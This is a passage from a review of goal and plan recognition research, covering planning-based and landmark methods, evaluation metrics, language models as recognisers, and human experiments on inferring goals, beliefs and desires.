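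Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure the burden that questions place on a user. They gave each question one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75 percent of the judgments that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring. Nearly all of this agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking, and the number of words in them hardly mattered.

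The same researchers tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers. They adapted a rule from Dong and colleagues to weigh how much a question would reveal instead of how much its answer would improve the outcome. The adapted rule didn't reduce the burden on users. A fixed limit of one to three questions reduced that burden by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the task-completion score. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, and the limits kept only 49 to 80 percent of the improvement from asking questions.

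Even with better estimates, Horvitz's expected-utility rule would let a large enough benefit justify any action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option, offering a draft or suggestion that the user can reject, and treats permission as a separate condition that no benefit can outweigh. An assistant that is 99 percent sure its user wants a flight would still have to ask before buying it, unless the user had already authorised the purchase.

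## Ramírez and Geffner: using a planner to recognise goals

Lumière's experts had to specify how each need would show up in a user's behaviour, and Kautz's observer could recognise only the dishes in the cookbook. Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The designer describes what each action does and lists the candidate goals, and the planner works out the plans. A goal is a possible explanation if at least one of its optimal (lowest-cost) plans contains the observed actions.

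A planner given the effects of running, turning and kicking can find the pass missing from the football library, provided no shorter plan achieves the same goal. The method also handles an actor who has two goals at once. The designer combines them into a single goal and the planner searches for one plan that achieves both, whereas a library needs a rule for merging recipes.

### Turning observations into goals

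The method applies to *classical planning*, in which a state is a list of the facts that are true. An action has conditions that must hold beforehand, a list of facts it makes true or false, and a fixed cost. Each action always has the same result, and both the actor and the observer know the starting state.

A plan contains the observations if it includes them in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an actor who starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees the actor go from A to B and, some time later, from F to G. Some of the shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

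There may be far too many optimal plans to check one by one. Ramírez and Geffner instead change the planning problem so that the observations become extra goals. To test room C, the program does the following:

1. It adds a copy of the move from A to B that has the same effect and also switches on a marker, "A to B done".
2. It adds a copy of the move from F to G that switches on a marker of its own, "F to G done", and that the actor can use only if "A to B done" is already on.
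3. It finds the lowest cost of reaching C, ignoring the markers.
4. It finds the lowest cost of reaching C with both markers on.

If the two costs are equal, the observed moves fit an optimal plan for C. If the cost with the markers is higher, the moves would be a detour on the way to C, so the observer rules it out.

Another of their examples uses six lettered blocks in a tower. The actor will rearrange them to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY from top to bottom. The observer sees the actor lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. Only TRAY fits these actions, because T is its top letter and the actor has to set it aside until the other letters are stacked. In YEAST, T is the bottom letter and can stay on the table, and YEAR has no T.

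Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on about 2,400 problems of four kinds. In word puzzles with about 20 candidates, an average of ten words remained as candidates after 10 percent of the actions were seen, and fewer than four after 30 percent. The exact method took 20 to 24 minutes per puzzle. A fast approximation took about a third of a second, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74 to 94 percent. These tests couldn't show how the method handles human detours, because the actions in every problem came from a planner's optimal plan.

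### Weighing goals instead of ruling them out

Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) describes an actor who wanders across a grid and eventually reaches E, one of six possible destinations. The path isn't part of a shortest route to any of the six, so their 2009 method would rule them all out. The 2010 method gives each goal a probability.

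For each goal G, the planner finds two costs. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations O. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference between them:

Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G)))

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to a single choice between two plans. The function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 when Δ is very negative, through 0.5 when Δ is zero, to near 0 when Δ is very positive. The program then multiplies the result by the goal prior and normalises, as in Bayes' rule.

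To find both costs, the program attaches markers to the observed actions, and the goal requires the last marker to be on for one cost and off for the other. The researchers no longer had to modify the planner, so they could use any standard one.

Suppose an actor on a grid can step up, down, left or right at a cost of 1 per step, and the observer sees two steps up. Goal M is four cells directly above the start, goal L is four cells up and three to the left, and goal D is three cells below. With β = 1 and equal priors:

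| Goal | Cheapest route with the two steps | Cheapest route without them | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (above) | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| L (up and left) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| D (below) | 7 | 3 | +4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two steps lie on a shortest route to both M and L, but they are better evidence for M, because an actor heading for M had to go up or waste two steps, while an actor heading for L could just as well have started to the left. Ramírez and Geffner use a similar example to explain why they don't compare c(G, O) with the cost of the best plan overall. That comparison would give a difference of zero for both M and L.

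This formula treats the whole set of observations as one choice, unlike the step-by-step likelihood used earlier for the walker at the junction, so the observer can miss some of the actions in between. However, it considers only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, regardless of how many others there are. For example, 10 of the 35 shortest routes to L begin with two steps up. An actor who picked one of the 35 at random would start that way 29 percent of the time, but the formula gives 50 percent. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and consider it reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and few plans tie for the lowest cost.

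In the wandering example, the formula never rules out any destination, but the most likely ones change along the way. Early on, A, B and C are the most likely, and then C and D. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C, which at β = 1 makes C more than seven times as likely as A. The true destination, E, stands out only after step 11, so an assistant that had to act halfway would probably have helped with the wrong goal.

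Ramírez and Geffner tested the formula on six kinds of problem, three of which they translated from other researchers' plan libraries. On the word puzzles, with an exact planner, which always finds a lowest-cost plan, the true word was always among the most likely. But when the observer had seen 10 percent of the actions, six words tied for most likely on average. The exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per puzzle. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took under a minute, but at 10 percent its top answers never included the true word, and even with every action visible they included it only 73 percent of the time. The formula depends on small differences between costs, so a planner that overestimates one of them by a step or two can change the ranking. In the other five kinds of problem, the greedy planner did about as well as the exact one once the observer had seen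 half of the plan, except when guessing what a student on a campus was doing, where it was right 80 percent of the time and the exact planner was right every time.

### When the actor is inefficient

The formula tolerates small detours but handles large ones badly, because the observer becomes more confident as the actor's behaviour makes less sense under either goal. Suppose there are two goals with equal priors, and β = 1. If the actor is almost perfectly efficient, with Δ equal to 0 for one goal and 2 for the other, the better goal gets a probability of 0.81. If the actor wanders so much that the differences are 10 and 12, the better goal gets 0.88.

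Masters and Sardina's *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* shows that the leading cost-based systems can give counterintuitive results even when the actor is only slightly inefficient. It proposes a measure of how rational the actor seems, which the observer can use without knowing the true goal, and a formula that lowers the observer's confidence when the measure is low. If the observer reduced β from 1 to 0.1 for the wandering actor, the better goal's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.54. If a path fits none of the candidate goals well, it may also be that the true goal isn't on the list, and then watching for longer won't reveal it.

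### What else the model takes for granted

Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, examine the many, often unstated assumptions behind such models. Some concern the world, such as whether it moves in discrete steps or continuously and whether it changes by itself. Others concern the actor, such as whether they know about the observer and whether they are cooperative or adversarial. The 2010 formula assumes discrete steps, a world that changes only when the actor acts, and an actor who ignores the observer.

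That last assumption is easy to exploit. Someone heading for L could hide that goal by starting with two steps up, which would make the observer think M more likely without adding to the plan's cost. Starting with one step left would also add no cost, but it would raise the probability of L to 0.68. The formula can't show whether the actor chose the first move to mislead, to inform or for no reason.

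The observer in these models is also passive. In *active* goal recognition, the observer can act to get better evidence, such as by moving to another viewpoint or asking a question. After the two steps up, the observer would do best to watch the column to the left, since an actor heading for L has to enter it and an efficient actor heading for M never would.

### Landmarks: recognition without planning

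With 20 candidate goals, the 2010 method has to solve 40 planning problems, and many of them again whenever a new action arrives. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known algorithm solves all classical planning problems in polynomial time.

The observer can avoid some of this computation. If the observed actions are a detour for a goal, the optimal plan without them is the optimal plan overall, which the observer can compute before the actor moves. For route planning, Masters and Sardina (2019) report in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that a simpler formula gives results identical to the leading method's in less than half the time, under all but one set of conditions.

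Many researchers took up the planning approach, and *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) describes goal recognition as a major subject of research in its own right. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) shows how to recognise goals without running a planner for each one. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, anyone who wants to put block E on block D must at some point be holding E. The program finds landmarks for each candidate goal and counts how many the actor has achieved. Finding all of them would be as hard as planning, but a fast algorithm that needs to run only once per problem finds many by assuming that actions never make a fact false.

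In their example, blocks R and S are on the table, E is on A, and D is on B. The actor is building a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD, again read from top to bottom. The observer misses the actor's first two moves and then sees the actor lift E off A and put it on D. The table compares the share of each word's landmarks achieved so far with the probabilities that the 2010 formula gives at β = 1 with equal priors.

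| Word | Landmarks achieved | Probability from the cost difference |
|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0.47 |
| BED | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.47 |
| SAD | 5 of 11 (45%) | 0.06 |

Both RED and BED require E on D, so the two observed moves don't distinguish them, and the cost difference is the same for both. RED has more landmarks only because block R was already free at the start. The landmark score measures how close a goal is to completion, which also depends on things the actor didn't do. The score also doesn't drop much for SAD, although someone building SAD would have to take E off D again. Pereira and his co-authors also tried a score that gives more weight to landmarks shared by fewer goals. It gives RED 0.58 and puts SAD (0.44) ahead of BED (0.42).

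Even so, if the observer sees every action without error, and no candidate goal is part of another, the landmark method always ranks the true goal first or tied for first. Across 15 kinds of problem, it never took more than about a second, while the 2010 method sometimes hit a 20-minute limit. In problems about robots moving containers in a dock, with half of the plan visible, the landmark method returned one goal and was right 67 percent of the time. The 2010 method returned two goals on average, and the true goal was among them 33 percent of the time.

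### How tied answers raise the score

Most researchers in this field count an answer as correct if the true goal is among the goals the program returns. A program that always returned every candidate goal would therefore have perfect accuracy.

The landmark method can return only the goals with the highest score, or also those that score within a chosen margin of it. On Blocks World puzzles with 20 candidate words and 10 percent of the actions visible, Pereira and colleagues report 39.9 percent accuracy with no margin, with an average of 1.05 words returned. With a margin of 20 percentage points, accuracy rose to 86.4 percent, but the method returned 8.92 words on average. Nine words drawn at random from the 20 would include the right one 45 percent of the time.

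Precision corrects for this by scoring each problem as 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise. If the program returns the true goal along with three others, it scores 0.25.

Some papers use "accuracy" for another measure, which also gives credit for every wrong goal the program leaves out. On that measure, a program that returns one wrong word out of 20 scores 90 percent, because it correctly leaves out 18 words.

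### Benchmarks with one plan per goal

In most of these tests the actor is a planner, so the results may depend on which planner it is. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* that the standard datasets come from planners that search in similar ways. These datasets don't test a recogniser on different plans for the same goal, though a real actor could choose any of several equally good plans. The researchers used a planner to generate five plans for each goal, then removed some of the actions at random. In one blocks puzzle with half of the actions visible, the landmark method recognised the goal from only one of the five plans.

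They then counted the method as right about a goal only if it succeeded on a required share of the five versions. The table shows the percentage of returned goals that were correct:

| Actions seen | Must succeed on at least one version | Must succeed on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 13 |
| 50% | 90 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that even the leading recogniser suffers from planner bias. But part of the fall comes from requiring the recogniser to be right on all five versions. A recogniser that was right 60 percent of the time, independently for each version, would be right on all five only 8 percent of the time. The versions also differ in which actions the researchers removed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. It does show that testing one plan per goal can make a recogniser look more dependable than it is, especially when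 the observer sees little of the plan. The researchers tested only the landmark method, so the size of the problem for cost-based methods is unknown.

### Language models as recognisers

A language model might recognise goals without a planner or landmarks, by drawing on what it learned in training. In May 2026, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* on four kinds of problem: stacking blocks, a student's activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and the dock robots. "Zero-shot" means the models got no worked examples. Each prompt described the possible actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to score every goal and return the goal or goals with the highest score.

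The table gives accuracy, then precision, as percentages:

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 / 39 | 67 / 28 | 47 / 15 | 44 / 16 |
| 50% | 69 / 64 | 77 / 54 | 45 / 32 | 36 / 23 |
| 100% | 99 / 89 | 97 / 94 | 79 / 66 | 45 / 32 |

With 10 percent of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model small enough to run on the researchers' own machine, seems far more accurate than the landmark method, but it returned an average of 4.9 goals from lists of about 14. The landmark method returned an average of 1.3 and had higher precision. GPT-4o's results on the campus problems are an extreme case. With 10 percent of the actions visible, it was 100 percent accurate but returned an average of 1.9 of the two candidate goals.

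When every action was visible, a model could find the goal without guessing by carrying out the actions in order and comparing the final state with each goal. GPT-OSS-20B almost always found the answer, GPT-5.4 missed it in about a fifth of problems, and GPT-4o missed it in more than half. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing usable and scored only 25 percent.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they combine new evidence with what they already know. The setup may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give its scores first. GPT-OSS-20B produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The researchers leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help. They also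 didn't tell the models that some actions might be missing, and several models treated the gaps as errors in the problem. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, but newer models may do better.

People may not recognise goals in any of these ways. Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, suggest that people match what they see to plans they already know and infer the likely goals from those plans. Their algorithm combines a plan library with the assumption that the actor is rational. They call it preliminary, but it fitted earlier data on human judgments significantly better than existing algorithms. Someone watching a cook might therefore rely on both remembered recipes and a sense of what would be efficient.

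## The maze experiments: do people infer goals by inverting a planner?

Ramírez and Geffner wanted a program to find the actor's true goal. Psychologists want to know which goal a human observer would attribute to the actor, even if the observer is mistaken. *Extended Goal Recognition* distinguishes these two purposes, which researchers rarely do. Baker and colleagues took up the psychological question in a 2009 paper that tested whether people's judgments match those of an observer who inverts a planner with Bayes' rule.

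### Expecting others to be efficient

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that we predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them and expecting them to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. If a thirsty man believes there is milk in the fridge, we expect him to open the fridge, even if we know the milk is gone.

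György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found a simpler form of this expectation in infants. In a 1995 experiment, one-year-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. In later experiments, infants could infer any one of the goal, the action and the surroundings from the other two.

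Gergely and his colleagues called this the teleological stance. It explains an action by a goal and the actual surroundings, without mentioning beliefs, so it can't account for the man at the empty fridge. Baker and colleagues based their 2009 models on it, and so assumed that the actor sees everything. They added false beliefs in later experiments with food trucks.

### Aliens in a maze

The first experiment used 99 short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The 16 participants were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge of the grid and was either solid or had a gap the alien could pass through. Each animation stopped partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely".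 The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one and averaged them.

In the models, a straight step costs the alien 1, a diagonal step √2 and a pause 1, until it reaches its goal. The alien chooses its moves by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers compared four observers who differ in the goals they consider:

- **Fixed goal (M1).** The alien heads for one marked goal throughout, so any detour is noise.
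- **Changing goal (M2).** After each move, there is some probability, γ, that the alien switches goals.
- **Subgoal (M3).** There is some probability, κ, that the alien means to pass through a particular square on the way to its final goal.
- **Last-move heuristic (H).** The observer uses only the most recent move. This is the same as assuming that the alien chooses its goal afresh after every move.

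### A detour past an open gap

Goals A and B are in the upper and lower right corners, and the alien starts on the other side of the wall. If the wall is solid, the alien has to go over the top to reach either goal, and people rated A and B about equally likely. If the wall has a gap, an alien that wants B can reach it sooner by going through. People who saw the alien go over the top of this wall gave B a much lower rating. The alien's moves were the same in both cases, so the difference in ratings comes entirely from the route it didn't take.

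Suppose, with invented costs, that A and B are the only goals, they start out equally likely, and β = 1. When the wall has a gap, the route over the top has a cost 1 lower than the route through the gap for an alien that wants A, and 2 higher for an alien that wants B. If we treat the route as a single choice, the alien goes over the top with probability 0.73 if it wants A and 0.12 if it wants B. Seeing it go over the top therefore raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.86. If the wall is solid, the alien has to go over the top whichever goal it has, so the probability of A stays at 0.50.

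Now suppose the alien makes three moves that fit both goals equally well, and then a move towards B that is 2 units better for B and 2 units worse for A. In the changing-goal model, let the alien choose afresh between A and B a quarter of the time. The table shows the probability that each observer gives to A:

| Observer | After the detour | After three ambiguous moves | After the move towards B |
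|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Changing goal | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Last-move heuristic | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The ratings followed the pattern in the middle row. While the recent moves were ambiguous, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered the detour. When the alien turned towards B, they immediately switched to B. In the experiment itself, the fixed-goal model still favoured A after the turn, and the subgoal model moved only weakly towards B.

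### Why the crude rule almost ties

Baker and colleagues measured how closely each model's probabilities rose and fell with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match. They used cross-validation, which checks a model against data held back from the fitting, so that a model with an extra parameter gained no unfair advantage. The table includes their two later experiments:

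| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-move heuristic (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, the heuristic came within 0.01 of the best model. In most of the animations, the alien's last move pointed to the same goal as its whole path, so an observer could ignore the earlier moves without losing accuracy. All of the heuristic's large errors came from animations that had a gap in the wall and stopped at the tenth or eleventh move, when the alien's recent moves were ambiguous but its earlier route was not. These animations also produced most of the fixed-goal and subgoal models' large errors.

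The overall correlations therefore understate how differently the models behave. The evidence that people consider the alien's whole path, not just where it is heading, comes from a small subset of the 99 animations. The evidence in that subset is clear, because the heuristic rated A and B about equally and people did not.

In Experiment 2, 16 other people saw the alien's whole path and then judged which goal it "had in mind" at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models assign one final goal to the entire path, so they predict the same answer at every point. People's answers varied along the path, and these two models predicted them poorly. But asking about the goal at one moment hints that it may have been different at others, and Baker and colleagues accept that the task may have made people readier to infer a change of goal.

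### When a detour is deliberate

In Experiment 3, twenty-three people watched an alien travel to one marked goal several times, usually from different starting points. They then predicted whether it would travel from a new start by a direct route or by one that passed through a square where it might have had a subgoal.

People expected the indirect route if the alien had previously detoured through the same square, and more strongly the larger the detour was and the more often they had seen it. They didn't expect it when a wall explained the bend in the path. The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicts the direct route. The changing-goal model, which the researchers had to extend for this task, treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes in future.

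Bayes' rule explains why people need to see a detour more than once to infer a subgoal. Suppose that 60 percent of aliens have a subgoal (the best-fitting value of κ), and that it's equally likely to be any of the grid's 136 squares. Then the probability that a particular square is the subgoal is only 0.0044, while the probability that there is no subgoal is 0.40. Suppose also that an alien is 20 times as likely to pass through a square if that square is its subgoal. If we compare only these two explanations, the probability of the subgoal is 0.18 after one detour, 0.82 after two and 0.99 after three.

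Awkwardly, the changing-goal model best matched participants' ratings in two experiments, but the subgoal model did in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in an experiment. They calculated, without using the ratings, how well each model explained the aliens' paths. In every experiment, the model that explained the paths best also best matched the participants. This supports their suggestion, but they made it to explain a result they already had, and the participants could choose only among paths that the researchers had drawn.

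### What a high correlation leaves open

Tuning alone doesn't seem to explain why the models matched people's judgments. Each model has only one or two adjustable numbers, and *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report of the first two experiments, gives results for different values of them. With the probability of changing goals set at 0.25, the correlation in Experiment 1 stayed between 0.92 and 0.98 for every β from 0.25 to 4.

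The same robustness means the experiment provides little evidence about how rational people think the alien is. A move that is 2 units better for one goal than for the other multiplies the odds by about 1.6 at β = 0.25 and by about 3,000 at β = 4, yet both values fit the ratings well. In the 2009 experiments, the best-fitting β for the winning model was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The researchers attribute the differences to the instructions, the difficulty of the task and how direct the paths were.

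Averaging the ratings hides how individuals reason. If 10 of 16 people were certain of A and six were certain of B, the average rating for A would be 0.625, the same as if all 16 had thought A 62.5 percent likely. A model that outputs 0.625 would fit both cases equally well, although nobody in the first case has graded beliefs. The first case is realistic, since subjects in the BELIEVER experiments offered one hypothesis at a time. Participants in the maze experiments could express uncertainty, but the published correlations use only the averages.

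The experiments also made the observer's task easier than it usually is. Participants knew that the alien was intelligent and had a goal, and in the first two experiments letters marked the possible goals. Outside the laboratory, observers usually have to think of the possible goals themselves. Later work on open lists of goals addresses this problem. The effort each route required was also easy to judge, because in a maze it depends almost entirely on distance. Baker and colleagues note that people may be unusually good at planning movement in two dimensions and at interpreting it when they watch others.

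Finally, a good fit doesn't show how observers infer goals. They might hold a theory that others act efficiently and reason backwards from it, or they might imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own planning to see which goal would lead them along the same path. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their models are compatible with both accounts, and propose testing whether the way a person plans in a situation predicts how that person interprets others in it.

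### A robot arm that people read differently

An experiment by Berkovitz and Parush provides the clearest evidence against a purely rational observer. Thirty people watched a robot arm move toward one of two targets and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one it was reaching for. Each person saw 14 paths, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

People recognised the arm's target fastest when the arm kept farthest away from the other target. This path was straight for one target but the most curved for the other. If people judged goals by efficiency, they should have been fastest with the straight path for both targets.

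Treger and Kaminka simulated the 14 paths and measured how early different programs settled on the right target. Ramírez and Geffner's formula and two other cost-based methods accounted for 39 percent of the variation in people's response times. Treger and Kaminka's own program, which also uses a library of known paths, accounted for 69 percent, and for 80 percent when they removed the observed path from the library.

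They think participants remembered the curved paths from earlier trials and compared each new movement with them. This would explain why people hesitated over paths that overlapped with a path to the other target, even though they saw only one path at a time. The comparison uses 14 data points and concerns how quickly people decided, whereas the maze experiments measured which goals people thought likely. People could rely on efficiency in an unfamiliar maze and still rely on memory after watching the same arm a dozen times.

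### Puzzles that the observers had solved themselves

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, came close to running the test Baker and colleagues had proposed. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target square. Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of them impossible. They then watched an actor make a few moves and judged which of two squares the actor wanted to push the box to. The researchers analysed the answers of 95 people.

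They varied the direction of an important move, how long the actor paused before making it, and whether each goal was achievable. The table shows people's average confidence in one of the two goals:

| Goal being rated | Before any move | After evidence for it | After evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The achievable goal, when the move itself is informative | 0.56 | 0.81 (move towards it) | 0.24 (move away) |
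| The easy goal, when only the pause is informative | 0.69 | 0.86 (short pause) | 0.75 (long pause) |
| The goal with one good route, when the other has two | 0.50 | 0.58 (short pause) | 0.56 (long pause) |

The direction of the move influenced people's inferences most. Once people had seen an informative move, it made no difference whether the goal was achievable. The pause had less influence. A long pause made people less sure that the actor wanted the easy goal, because an easy goal shouldn't need much thought, but it had almost no effect on whether they thought the actor was choosing between two routes.

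Before any move, people rated easier goals as more likely, a possibility the maze models ignored. Zhang and colleagues modelled this preference with a goal prior. They scored a goal's difficulty as the length of its shortest solution plus 5, treated impossible goals as if they took 26 steps, and gave each of the two goals a prior proportional to the other's difficulty. If one goal takes five steps and the other is impossible, the scores are 10 and 31, and the easy goal gets a prior of 31/41, or 0.76. Across the 20 puzzles, this prior correlated with people's ratings at 0.91.

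The researchers then compared models of how the actor plans. One used Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares complete optimal plans. Another used an online planner, which looks a limited distance ahead, moves, and plans again. A third used the choices that participants had made when solving the puzzles themselves. The online planner and the participants' own choices both predicted people's judgments much better than Ramírez and Geffner's method. People seem to expect others to plan with limited foresight, much as they do themselves.

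Part of that advantage comes from the design. In two of the three kinds of puzzle, the researchers chose moves that fit the best plans for both goals, so a method based on complete plans could not favor either goal. Because the online planner did at least as well as the participants' own choices, the results don't settle whether people imagine themselves in the actor's place or apply a general theory of how others plan. Participants gave up on impossible puzzles after about 15 steps on average, compared with 36 for the planner.

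### Goals that involve other people

The aliens in the 2009 mazes acted alone. In the same year, Ullman and colleagues published *Help or Hinder*, which models an actor whose goal depends on someone else's. A helper benefits when the other agent does well, a hinderer when it does badly. The observer has to infer what the other agent wants, then judge whether the actor's moves make sense as an attempt to help or hinder it. Ullman and colleagues found that this model matched people's judgments better than a simpler one based on visual cues.

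Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend the approach to pairs of people who act together. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck can share a burrito by biting from it in turn, fetch a knife and divide it, or walk away. The model adds a social cost to the physical effort:

cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here *risk* measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, and *I* is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 to 1. The exponent γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort and is unrelated to the γ in the maze models.

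Suppose that biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and takes no effort, that fetching a knife takes 2 units of effort and carries no risk, and that γ is 1. For a close couple with an intimacy of 0.9, the risk of biting counts as 0.4, so they bite. For two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, it counts as 3.6, so they fetch the knife. An observer who sees two people share bites can infer that they are close. But if the knife is at another truck and fetching it takes 5 units of effort, both pairs would rather bite, and sharing becomes much weaker evidence of closeness.

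In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people made this kind of adjustment. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at about 0.99 in each of three pairs of experiments. When the researchers fitted the model to stories about food and applied it to stories about things like sharing a sleeping bag or disclosing a salary, the correlation was still 0.98. Each story's predictions came from a model fitted to the other stories.

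These correlations are for averages over 16 stories, so errors on individual stories cancel out. The researchers also added a feature to the model after registering their plans. One rival model did not represent relationships and the other ignored desire and effort, so neither could have produced the whole pattern. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people weigh desire, effort and closeness together, but weaker evidence that they do it by inverting a planner.

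The study does relax one limit of the mazes. A language model, rather than the researchers, proposed the options the pair could have chosen in each story and scored them for effort, risk and how well they satisfied the pair's desire. The researchers still decided which things participants would infer, such as how much the pair wanted the food or how close the two were.

### Actors with bodies

Maze experiments represent the actor as a dot, with no hands to carry things and no objects to knock over. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents GenEA, a model that gives the actor a body and includes physics. GenEA plans at three levels: which actions to take, how the limbs move, and how gravity then affects the objects. The Boltzmann rule makes plans more probable when their movements use less kinetic energy.

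In the first experiment, 60 people saw someone begin to rearrange some blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person wanted. On other trials, they saw the final arrangement and judged which of two first moves had led to it. In one example, lifting a red block lets the blocks resting on it fall into place, so a single move does most of the rearranging. GenEA's preferences correlated with people's at 0.88. A version without the physics did significantly worse. GenEA also did better than ChatGPT v5.0, though OpenAI has since released stronger models.

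After the researchers set aside recoloured copies, the test had only nine goal problems and eight action problems, each with two possible answers. Two further experiments reached correlations of 0.93 and 0.91, but participants judged whether someone would use one hand or both and how hard an obstacle course looked, so these experiments tested people's ideas about plans more than their ability to infer goals.

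Shah and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer. People were slower when GenEA gave the two options similar probabilities, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in the two block experiments. GenEA's probabilities explained these times better than people's own ratings did, which is some evidence that the model captures part of how people reach their answers as well as the answers themselves. But the researchers claim only to have identified the problem that people solve when they interpret such actions. They say the mind may reach similar answers with a collection of smaller models that need less computation.

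## The food-truck experiments: inferring a false belief and a desire together

Unlike the aliens in the mazes, people often can't see everything from the start, and they sometimes walk somewhere only to find that what they want isn't there. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student leaving his office for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From his door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

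People who watch an animation of this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck never appears in the animation, so an observer who considered only the trucks on campus would think the detour was pointless.

### Seeing, believing and planning

The model behind these experiments treats the student as the actor in a POMDP. He sees whatever is in his line of sight. He starts with a probability for each thing the far spot might hold (the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing) and updates these by Bayes' rule when he sees more. Each step reduces his total reward by 1, and eating at a truck adds that truck's reward. He plans using his current beliefs and chooses among actions by the Boltzmann rule. He doesn't need a separate goal of finding out what is behind the building, because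 looking is worthwhile whenever it is likely enough to lead to a better lunch.

The observer knows neither what the student believed at the start (b₀) nor what he wants (d), and has to infer both. The first version of the model, by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gives each truck one of seven rewards between −20 and 100, which makes 343 possible sets of desires. It combines each of these with a range of initial beliefs and scores every combination:

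P(b₀, d | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(b₀, d) × P(a₁ | b₁, d) × … × P(aₙ | bₙ, d)

Here b₁ is the student's belief after his first look around, b₂ is his belief one step later, and so on. The observer knows what the student can see from every square, and so can work out each belief from the one before. The formula is the earlier one for goals, with the student's belief in place of the true state.

### One action is not enough

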